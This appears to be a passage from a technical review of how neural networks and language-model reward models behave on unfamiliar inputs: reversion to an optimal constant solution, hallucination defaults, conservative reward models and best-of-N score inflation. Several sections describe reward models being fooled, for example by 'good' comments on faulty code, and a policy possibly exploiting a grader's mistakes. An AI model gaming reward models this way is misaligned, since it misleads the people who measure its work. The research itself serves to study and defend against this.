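A pessimistic agent can reject a good action because it is new. Suppose an established treatment has an average benefit of 0.6 in 400 patients and a new one has an average of 0.8 in 4 patients. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the agent subtracts $\kappa=2$ standard errors from each average, the lower confidence bounds are 0.55 and 0.30, so it chooses the established treatment. With the same average in 100 patients, the new treatment would have a bound of 0.70 and the agent would choose it, but an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot collect those extra results.

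Cohen and Hutter's theorem has the same drawback, because it applies to any unprecedented event, including a beneficial one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first use of a life-saving procedure to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, who found that always planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good. *Pessimism's Paradox* likewise reports that conservative offline training can have the opposite of its intended effect.

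A pessimistic agent favours familiar actions, which are not always safe. Suppose the records contain thousands of guesses but hardly any cases of declining to answer. Guessing has an estimated reward of −0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while declining has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. With $\kappa=1$, the lower bounds are −0.6 and −1, so the agent guesses. If the designer knows that declining always earns 0, they can enter that value without an uncertainty penalty, and the agent will decline.

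## Experiments on image and text predictors

A network trained without any pessimistic penalty may still become cautious on unfamiliar inputs if its predictions revert toward the optimal constant solution (OCS). Early experiments gave little reason to expect such reversion. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep neural networks are easily fooled*, produced images that people cannot recognise but that classifiers label with high confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting images whose highest class probability falls below a threshold only partly solves this problem.

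According to Kang and colleagues' summary of *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs than on familiar ones, so a low top probability is a surprisingly effective sign that an input is OOD. This is more encouraging than the previous finding but compatible with it, since someone who searches for confident errors can find them even if confidence is lower on average.

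The confidence scores of ordinary and OOD images also overlap heavily, which the average does not show. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector on 44 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With each classifier's threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the detector also accepted an average of 52.7% of OOD images, ranging from 27.0% for the best classifier to 72.0% for the worst. Some of the "OOD" images showed ImageNet classes, which probably inflates these figures a little.

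### The reversion experiments

Kang and colleagues tested whether falling confidence is part of a more general movement toward the OCS. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs with artificial corruptions | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Sketches and other renditions | ResNet50 |
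| OfficeHome product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace portraits | Blurred portraits | VGG-style |

DistilBERT is a small transformer that processes text. The others are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image.

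Kang and colleagues used three losses. On the six datasets with classes, they trained classifiers with cross-entropy, and reward predictors with squared error on the payoffs of the photograph game (+1, −4 and 0). On the skin and face datasets, which have continuous labels, they trained networks to predict a mean and a standard deviation with the Gaussian likelihood loss. They repeated each training run five times.

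To measure the shift, they trained a simpler model to distinguish the test set from the training data. The OOD score is the average probability this model gives that test inputs come from the test set. It is 0.5 if the model cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For images, the model was a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For text, it was another DistilBERT.

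They also measured the distance between the predictions and the OCS, using the mean squared difference for reward predictors and the KL divergence from the OCS for the other networks. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives one class 99% probability and splits the rest evenly has a distance of 2.22. At 50% the distance is 0.51, and at 10% it is zero.

As the out-of-distribution score rose, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution. The trend was fairly consistent across losses, networks and types of shift, with some exceptions. Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs, such as images, and say they cannot yet predict exactly when predictions will revert or how far.

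### Reversion or shrinking outputs

The classifier results also fit a simpler explanation, that the network's outputs shrink toward zero. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If all the logits shrink toward zero, the probabilities become equal. When the classes are equally common, equal probabilities are the OCS, so shrinking logits and reversion to the OCS produce the same predictions.

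Kang and colleagues use the Gaussian networks to distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the age network from earlier predicts a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3 for a clear face. If both outputs shrank by half, they would become 15.5 and 1.5, and the network would appear more certain. If they instead moved halfway to the OCS, they would become 35.5 and about 12, and the network would appear less certain. In the experiments, the predicted variance rose as the shift increased, which is consistent with movement toward the OCS.

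Kang and colleagues trained a Gaussian network to predict the values of handwritten digits from MNIST, then rotated images of the digit 6. As the rotation increased, the predictions moved toward the optimal constant solution (OCS). If all ten digits are equally common, the OCS has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.9.

The argument from rising variance depends on how the network encodes its standard deviation. Some networks output its logarithm. If the labels for such a network have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, raw outputs of zero correspond exactly to the OCS, so outputs shrinking toward zero could also make the predicted variance rise.

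The reward predictors provide clearer evidence because the OCS for naming a class in CIFAR-10 is −3.5, whereas shrinkage would bring every predicted reward toward 0. When Kang and colleagues added noise to photographs of cars, the average predictions moved toward −3.5 for naming a class and 0 for abstaining.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

The Amazon reviews are the only evidence from text or from a transformer. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs. If a model gave its answer 95% probability when it was right and 60% when it was wrong, regardless of who wrote the review, keeping only the errors would lower its average confidence to 60% even if the change of users had no effect. A comparison with misclassified reviews from the original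 users would have controlled for this.

The OOD score can also be misleading. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a subset of the training distribution can get a high score. For example, if the training data show all kinds of weather, a test set of snow scenes is easy to recognise, but the main network has learned from snow scenes and may classify them well. The score also cannot exceed 1, so slightly unusual photographs and pure noise get the same score if the simpler model can separate each perfectly from the training data.

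The distance measure works only if the datasets have similar label frequencies, as Kang and colleagues note. Suppose 90% of the training images show cats and 10% show dogs. A completely confident prediction has a KL distance from the OCS of 0.11 if it is "cat" and 2.30 if it is "dog". A classifier that is always certain and correct would therefore have an average distance of 0.33 on the training distribution but 0.11 on a test set of cats alone, and its predictions would appear to have moved toward the OCS.

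### The mechanism inside the network

Kang and colleagues looked for the cause of reversion in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A typical layer multiplies a feature vector by a weight matrix and adds biases. The researchers measured the squared length of this product for shifted inputs and divided it by the figure for ordinary inputs. In the later layers, this ratio fell as they rotated the MNIST digits further or added more noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the effect became stronger as the features passed through more layers.

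A weight matrix amplifies vectors in some directions more than in others. As the shift increased, a smaller share of each feature vector lay along the directions that the next matrix amplified most, which explains why the product of the matrix and the vector became shorter.

Finally, they set the features near the end of the network to zero and computed the output from the remaining biases. The result was close to the OCS for both a classifier and a reward predictor. This is important to the explanation because vanishing features alone could have made the output approach any constant, not necessarily the OCS.

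A network's output can level off far from the average label. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with sigmoid units on $x^2$, using inputs from −3 to 3. The average label for evenly spaced points in that range is 3, but outside it the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The sigmoid function flattens out for large positive and negative inputs, so the units' values had nearly stopped changing but still contributed to the output.

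Kang and colleagues found the same internal pattern in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and other renditions, and similar trends in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. The shrinkage can occur even though layer normalisation resets the scale of a layer's values, because a vector of normal length can still point away from the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies.

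Rocha and colleagues argue that reversion and growing outputs occur in different settings. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation limits a network's internal values, and sufficiently distant inputs in high dimensions leave little except the biases to determine the output. A network with few inputs, unlimited outputs and no normalisation has none of these restraints, so its outputs can grow. They add that reversion can be more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than an absurdly large number.

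The experiments suggest that the first two restraints are not essential, because the reward predictors had unlimited outputs and features also shrank in the networks without normalisation. That leaves the high dimension and limited size of image inputs as likely reasons for the difference.

### Abstaining on shifted images

Kang and colleagues compared three agents on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets to see whether reversion leads to cautious actions. One agent took the action with the highest predicted reward. Another used an ordinary classifier and picked the most probable label. The third, which they call an oracle, had information not normally available and served as an upper bound.

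The oracle also started from an ordinary classifier. Kang and colleagues used the shifted test set to adjust its confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number. The oracle then abstained whenever the adjusted top probability was below 80%, the break-even point for these payoffs.

All three agents earned similar rewards on the training distribution. As the shift grew, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, whereas the classifier almost never did. The reward predictor also earned increasingly more than the classifier, and its rewards were much closer to the oracle's than to the classifier's. Kang and colleagues say that their method probably falls short of the state of the art.

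The payoffs made it easy for the reward predictor to switch to abstaining. With a penalty of 4, a confident prediction needs to drift only about 20% of the way to the OCS, as calculated earlier, before abstaining has the higher predicted reward. With 17 or 26 equally common classes, the OCS for naming a class is −3.71 or −3.81, so abstaining is still a much better default. A high rate of abstention therefore does not show that predictions had come close to the OCS. A penalty of 0.5 would make the test more demanding, because with ten classes the switch comes after about 73% of the drift.

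The classifier was also a weak baseline, because it had never learned to abstain. A fairer comparison would have an ordinary classifier abstain below 80% confidence, without tuning that threshold on the shifted images. The experiment supports the claim that the training target affects what an agent does by default, but it does not show that reward prediction works better than a simple confidence threshold.

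### Inputs that move predictions away from the OCS

Kang and colleagues also report two cases in which reversion failed. In one, they altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the predictions for them were further from the OCS. The altered digits also produced larger features at every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the features more closely with the network's weights, the opposite of what happens in reversion.

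The other failure occurred on the face dataset, without an attacker. Blurring the images moved predictions toward the OCS, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away. The features' magnitude fell with more blur and rose with more noise. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they did not test this explanation.

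Blur removes fine texture and noise adds it, so the two corruptions can have opposite effects on a network that relies on texture. The direction in which a prediction moves therefore depends on which patterns the shift adds or removes and on how unusual the input is. If a reward predictor had learned to associate a certain texture with high reward, noise resembling that texture could raise its score for a risky action.

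### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers a related explanation for why classifiers can often detect objects from new categories. It proposes that classifiers mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, rather than to the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on dogs and trains may have features for fur, ears and wheels. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of these features, so the highest logit is lower.

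One test used a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At one activation threshold, images from those classes had about ten active features, compared with about six for images from the other four. Training had moved the familiar classes away from the centre of the feature space, while most of the unfamiliar images stayed near it.

To check whether the missing features concerned the objects themselves, Dietterich and Guyer trained another classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains. They blurred the object in each image, left the background sharp and recorded which features changed. They tested the classifier on seven new kinds of object, such as cats and buses. For the image with the lowest top logit, weaker activity in features that normally respond to the object and raise the score accounted for a drop of 6.23 points. The other groups of object-related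 features accounted for about 1.29 points.

The same features explained nearly all the variation in score among the 857 images of new objects. These features were more active in the images hardest to detect as OOD than in an average familiar image. This fits the overlap in confidence between familiar and OOD images, since an object from a new category can still have many familiar parts.

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions they derived from the hypothesis. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new object is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

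They predicted that hiding a familiar object would make it seem new. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The low score comes from missing information rather than a new category, though a cautious response to a hidden object may be sensible.

Training on more categories should also help, because the network would learn more detailed features. Adding 80 extra classes to a ten-class task raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. New objects still activated fewer features than familiar ones after this broader training.

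The remaining prediction was that the highest logit would work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much features normally vary. On the six-class CIFAR-10 task, the AUROC was 0.883 for the highest logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein later found the opposite on average across their 44 ImageNet classifiers. With each test set to pass 95% of ordinary images, 49.0% of OOD images passed the logit test and 42.5% passed the Mahalanobis test. The datasets, networks and measure were different, so this does not overturn the original result, but logits clearly do not always work better.

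The familiarity hypothesis supports the first part of Kang and colleagues' proposed mechanism, that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker features. Dietterich and Guyer did not test whether the outputs then approach the OCS. Their unfamiliar images also belonged to none of the available classes, whereas Kang and colleagues kept the classes the same and changed the images.

The hypothesis also implies that some new inputs will cause no caution. A photograph of a dog beside an unknown animal still contains all the features of a dog, so the unknown animal may not affect the top score. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that methods based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network represents poorly. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which classifiers confidently mistake new categories for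 very similar familiar ones. An agent may therefore abstain on television static but act confidently on a new species that closely resembles a known one.

### Feature norms in other networks

Other researchers have used feature norms directly to detect OOD inputs. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unseen images often produce shorter feature vectors, but that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks can still activate a network's filters. Its method chooses the group of layers where the norm best separates training images from artificial OOD images made from them. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) combines the norm with three angle measures, because a single measure may not work well, especially with many classes.

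Small norms are less reliable in larger and more varied networks. Müller and Hein report that the pattern does "not hold generally" and that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Norms also vary among ordinary images. According to *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024), a perfect picture of a cat can have an unusually long feature vector.

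Plain black or single-colour images often produce small features, as reversion would require. In several networks that Müller and Hein tested, however, this led the Mahalanobis detector to accept such images as familiar. With one network, the detector failed on 14 of 17 kinds of simple artificial image, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images of each kind. After Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to the same length, it failed on none. Across the 44 classifiers and five more realistic OOD datasets, the rescaling reduced the average share of OOD images that the detector accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. The direction of a feature vector is therefore useful for detecting novelty even when its length is misleading.

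The network's weights can discard some of that information. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small weights learned during training help to separate the known classes but also suppress features that could reveal an unknown one. Their detector uses the features from both before and after the weights are applied, and both versions contributed to its performance. An earlier layer can therefore still contain evidence of novelty when the prediction is near the OCS, and a separate detector could use that evidence to make the agent abstain.

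## Experiments on language models and their reward models with unfamiliar questions

The reversion experiments of 2023 mostly used networks that learned one task from one dataset. A language model instead learns first from a vast body of text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of examples of the intended task (fine-tuning). A question can look like the fine-tuning data and still require knowledge the model lacks. For example, a request for a biography has the same form for a president and an obscure footballer, but the model may have learned almost nothing about the footballer.

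Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call such questions unfamiliar. Their paper, which appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025, has the same first author as the 2023 paper on reversion but makes a different claim. In the earlier work, predictions moved toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) for all the training data. A pretrained model, they now propose, defaults to the best single guess for the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone:

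$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. As in the formula for the OCS, the guess $P$ does not depend on the question.

Pretraining has already linked familiar questions to their answers, and fine-tuning can use those links. Unfamiliar questions lack them, so the model struggles to learn each answer individually. It can still lower its loss by giving all the unfamiliar questions the response that fits them best as a group. According to the hypothesis, it then gives the same response to unfamiliar questions after training.

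This mechanism differs from the one in the 2023 paper, where the training data didn't include the unfamiliar inputs and their features shrank. Here, the fine-tuning data includes unfamiliar questions, and the model learns a default response to them. Developers can change that default by changing the fine-tuning examples.

### Supervised training

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the open language model Llama 2 7B. Their questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. To measure how unfamiliar an MMLU question was, they showed the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question, and took the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

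In the first MMLU dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

The second result supports the new hypothesis over reversion to the overall average. The predictions moved toward the average of the labels on the unfamiliar examples, which made up half of the fine-tuning data. The average over all the labels was different, at 12.5% each for A and D and 37.5% each for B and C.

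The researchers made three datasets for TriviaQA. One labelled every question with its true answer, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. Another replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model trained on it increasingly gave that response to unfamiliar test questions.

The third dataset had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions. The model trained on it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer. The second model's caution therefore depended on having those labels on unfamiliar questions, not on how many there were.

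The MMLU cutoff for "unfamiliar" was 0.36, which corresponds to a 70% probability for the right answer. A question that the pretrained model would get right two times out of three therefore counted as unfamiliar. A developer who relabelled all unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" would teach the model to withhold many correct answers.

### Rewards for guessing and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the best blind guess is the action with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 under one reward function and 0 under the other. On a four-option question, a random guess earns on average

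$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

This is better than −3 and worse than 0, so the hypothesis predicts that the models will guess under the first reward function and abstain under the second. They increasingly did so as the questions became less familiar.

By the same calculation, abstaining should become the default on MMLU whenever its reward is above −1.75. TriviaQA doesn't list possible answers, so a blind guess is nearly always wrong. If such a guess were right 2% of the time, it would earn −2.9 on average, and a reward of −2.8 for abstaining would be enough to make abstaining the default.

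Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had taught the model to choose the abstain option half of the time on MMLU and to say "I don't know" 40% of the time on TriviaQA. The starting policy therefore already tried both answering and abstaining, and the MMLU runs had no KL penalty to keep the model close to that policy. The rewards came from the known answers, not from a learned reward model, so this test shows how a policy behaves when its rewards are accurate.

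Many developers now train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A blind guess with a 25% chance of being right then earns 0.25 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such rewards often make models' confidence less accurate and increase the rate of incorrect answers. In the paper's method, the model also states its confidence, and the reward includes a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). For an answer with a 25% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.75 if the model claims certainty and about 0.19 if it states 25%. Training with this reward improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, and kept accuracy high on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

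*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models, while models trained with two Brier-based rewards were well calibrated in the main test. These experiments measured stated confidence, not abstention, but they support the earlier finding in newer models: the reward for an uncertain answer affects what a model does when it is unsure.

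### Reward models with a high or low default

Kang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In both of their datasets, half of the familiar examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in one dataset and all incorrect in the other.

As the test questions became less familiar, the first reward model's predictions moved toward 1 and the second's toward 0, whether the answer was right or wrong. If half the examples were unfamiliar, the averages over all the data would be 0.75 and 0.25, so this result also favours the narrower hypothesis. The two reward models had the same architecture and the same kind of familiar data, but on an obscure subject one would approve nearly every answer and the other would reject nearly every answer.

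When a policy learns from such predictions, overestimating the reward can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a biography contains four true claims and one false one, and the reward is +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. The correct score is 5, or 8 without the false claim. A reward model that mistakes the false claim for a true one gives 10, so reinforcement learning encourages the policy to invent facts. If the fifth claim is instead true and the reward model mistakes it for false, the policy learns to leave it out, and the biography is shorter but still accurate.

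### Building a conservative reward model

A conservative reward model, as Kang and colleagues use the term, avoids overestimating the reward of unfamiliar responses. This is caution by design, but it works through the training data and needs no penalty on the scores. They built one in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained language model to write the desired kind of text.
2. Have it write responses to a set of prompts.
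3. Label those responses with their true rewards.
4. Fine-tune the same pretrained model on the labelled responses to predict the rewards.

The language model and its reward model start from the same pretrained model, so they lack the same knowledge. Given an unfamiliar name, the language model makes up claims, most of which are false and receive low rewards. The reward model thus learns to associate claims it cannot check with low rewards.

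This link no longer holds when a stronger model writes the training responses. If that model correctly names the birthplace of an obscure footballer, the response gets a high label even though the reward model cannot verify it. Enough examples like this train the reward model to give high scores to statements it cannot verify. The standard reward model in the experiment learned from responses by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to the same prompts.

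The tasks were to write short biographies and to describe the plots of films and books. FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into separate facts and checks them against retrieved documents, was too slow and expensive to score every response during reinforcement learning. Each reward model therefore learned from 10,000 examples labelled by FActScore and then scored the responses instead.

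On held-out responses from the supervised model, the standard reward model vastly overestimated the rewards when the subjects were unfamiliar, but the conservative one did not. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning, starting from the supervised model. The table gives the average share of true facts in the resulting texts.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
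|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so its higher share of true facts did not come from writing almost nothing. For a text with ten true facts, raising the share from 0.45 to 0.80 cuts the number of false facts from about twelve to two or three. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the model trained with the conservative reward model wrote one vague sentence about short films with puppets.

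The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the low default. The conservative reward model was trained on text by Llama 2 and then scored text by Llama 2, whereas the standard one was trained on text by GPT-3.5 before scoring Llama 2's. Some of the standard model's errors may come from that change. Adding true statements about obscure subjects to the Llama 2 samples could separate the two explanations, because it would raise the default without changing most of the text. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so a policy that learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes would look more truthful than it was.

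All these experiments used one small model released in 2023, which Kang and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each narrow task. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A model with more freedom or more training might memorise the answers to unfamiliar examples, and would then depend less on a blind guess. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their hypothesis covers only entirely unfamiliar questions. It does not predict how far a response should move toward the default when a question is partly familiar, such as when the model has learned which club a footballer played for but not where he was born.

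### Translated and scrambled text

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues ran a translation experiment to measure how a reward model behaves when prompts or responses change, without trying to control its default behaviour. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on comparisons, using pairs of summaries, and reported its accuracy and calibration error. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better summary got the higher score. Calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the response it scores higher and ranges from 50% to 100%.

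They did not tabulate average confidence, but it can be calculated from the other two figures if the model was overconfident at every level. The last column is based on that assumption.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
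| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

Translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy by almost seven points but barely changed its implied confidence, because the gaps between scores did not shrink accordingly.

In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they scrambled the responses lightly, accuracy again fell faster than confidence. Under heavy scrambling, confidence dropped sharply and caught up with accuracy, and the model became better calibrated than on ordinary text. Scrambling the prompts had much less effect, even when they were completely random.

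This drop in confidence is consistent with reversion, but a perfect judge would also become less confident, because two summaries reduced to random words are about equally bad. LeVine and colleagues note that the original preference may no longer hold for such text. The test also scrambled both responses in each pair, so it does not show whether nonsense would outscore an ordinary summary.

The level of the rewards gives further but ambiguous evidence. LeVine and colleagues detected shifted pairs with an energy score, $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which is high when both rewards are low. A pair with translated responses had a higher energy than an ordinary pair about 73% of the time. Translation may have lowered all the rewards, but the energy would also rise, from −2.0 to −0.7, if rewards of 2 and −2 both moved to 0.

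### Harder problems for step-by-step reward models

A process reward model scores a solution after each step, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Reading it this way lets researchers check whether the score is too high. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this by having a language model finish each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers.

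The study's main reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored solutions by six language models to two sets of problems. MATH500 resembled the reward model's training data, while the competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 were harder, and the study treated them as out-of-distribution. The reward model's calibration error was larger on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six language models. For a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, it rose from 0.11 to 0.51.

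Nearly all of the error on AIME was overestimation. On a single attempt, that version of Qwen solved 76% of the MATH500 problems and 14% of the AIME problems. Adding the overestimate of 0.51 to the 14% success rate gives an average score near 0.65, so the scores stayed high even though most of the solutions failed.

Park and colleagues also used the reward model to decide how many solutions to draw for each problem, up to 64, aiming for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. The reward model estimated the chance of success before the language model had written anything. With the original reward model, the average on AIME was just 1.25 draws. A single draw is enough only if the predicted chance of success is at least 99%, so the reward model must have given at least three-quarters of the AIME problems a chance that high.

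Part of the explanation may be that a process reward model learns to spot faulty steps, and an empty solution has none. Park and colleagues point out that the reward model also has no information about which language model will continue the solution. They retrained it to predict a range of success probabilities, using 500 problems from the MATH training set, and the error for the same version of Qwen on AIME fell to 0.07. The retraining changed the default on hard problems from confidence to caution without using any AIME problems. However, AIME is both unusual and difficult, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the shift from the effect of difficulty.

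### Rewording and misleading labels

Small changes to the text can reverse a reward model's judgement. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered a standard set of response pairs in 28 ways that preserved the meaning, or at least the correct ranking. They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that name the better response in words.

One of the scoring models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked 91% of the pairs correctly in their original form and 75% after another language model paraphrased them. On Python problems, accuracy fell from 93% to 22% when the researchers added the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the faulty one.

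An accuracy of 22% means the model scored the faulty program higher in most cases, presumably because it had learned to associate the word "good" with quality. Reversion alone cannot produce this result, because uniform reversion would leave the ranking unchanged and scores reduced to noise would give an accuracy of about 50%. Swapping letters for near-identical ones from other alphabets lowered the same model's accuracy to 59%, which is closer to what lost information would produce. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the two scores were in either case.

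Wu and colleagues made a reward model more robust by training it to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. On the hardest group of chat questions, this cut the average accuracy loss from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy on the unchanged questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

Testing a reward model on a different dataset can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones. After training on one collection of harmlessness comparisons, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its smaller teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from that collection, but by only 0.52 points on a different one. Keeping the model's internal features close to those of the pretrained model often improved transfer, and gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of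 60 comparisons. These results are again accuracies and rankings, so they show little about whether the scores moved closer together or stayed far apart.

### What reward models fall back on

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied the default behaviour more directly. They trained 25 reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different part of the same data, so that 20 models trained on any given pair of responses and five did not. They measured memorisation of a pair as the difference between the average probabilities that the two groups gave the preferred response. For example, if the average was 90% for models that had trained on the pair and 30% for those that had not, the difference would be 60 percentage points.

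The two datasets contained about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs of chatbot responses labelled with human preferences. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model tended to favour longer, more complex responses and those that complied with the user's request. It ranked these pairs well when people had preferred the same response, but had to memorise the pairs where they had preferred the other. The most heavily memorised pairs in one dataset included many where people had preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word.

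Training data can lead reward models to treat length as a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research that found longer responses over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. It also cites evidence that two ways of weakening the link between length and reward lower overall accuracy and more than double the failure rate on prompts where people want a longer answer.

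Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward model had also memorised incidental details of how the data was collected. In one dataset, whose responses came from 21 language models, it had learned which models people tended to like and recognised them by their style. In the other, it treated comparisons from a second wave of recruits differently. Neither pattern would help with responses from a new language model or preferences from a new group of people.

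The reward model kept separating responses by length and compliance, so these results do not look like movement toward an average. However, the shift was mild because the unseen pairs came from other users in the same datasets. Stranger inputs might produce a different result. The findings are also associations between features and predictions, and do not prove that length or compliance caused the predictions. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

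The reward model had to memorise some responses, including refusals. On unseen pairs, it tended to make mistakes when people had preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. "I don't know" is short and does not give the user what they asked for, so a reward model with these tendencies would probably score it below a long, invented answer, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to invent answers.

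## Experiments in which a system searches for high reward-model scores

Most of the experiments so far gave a model unusual inputs and recorded its typical predictions. An agent that picks the highest-scoring response out of many looks for exceptions instead, so reversion on average doesn't protect it. Researchers did a similar search when they looked for meaningless images that classifiers label with confidence.

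Suppose a reward model's scores for 990 ordinary responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for ten strange responses average −1 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores are normally distributed, a strange response has the highest score 56% of the time, because the strange responses' scores vary more.

### How selection inflates scores

Suppose next that N responses are equally good and that the reward model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The top score is then the largest error, and its average is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ and gets close to that value for very large N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses this standard result in its analysis of best-of-N sampling. The average top score rises from 1.54 for 10 responses to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, while the true quality of the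 chosen response stays the same.

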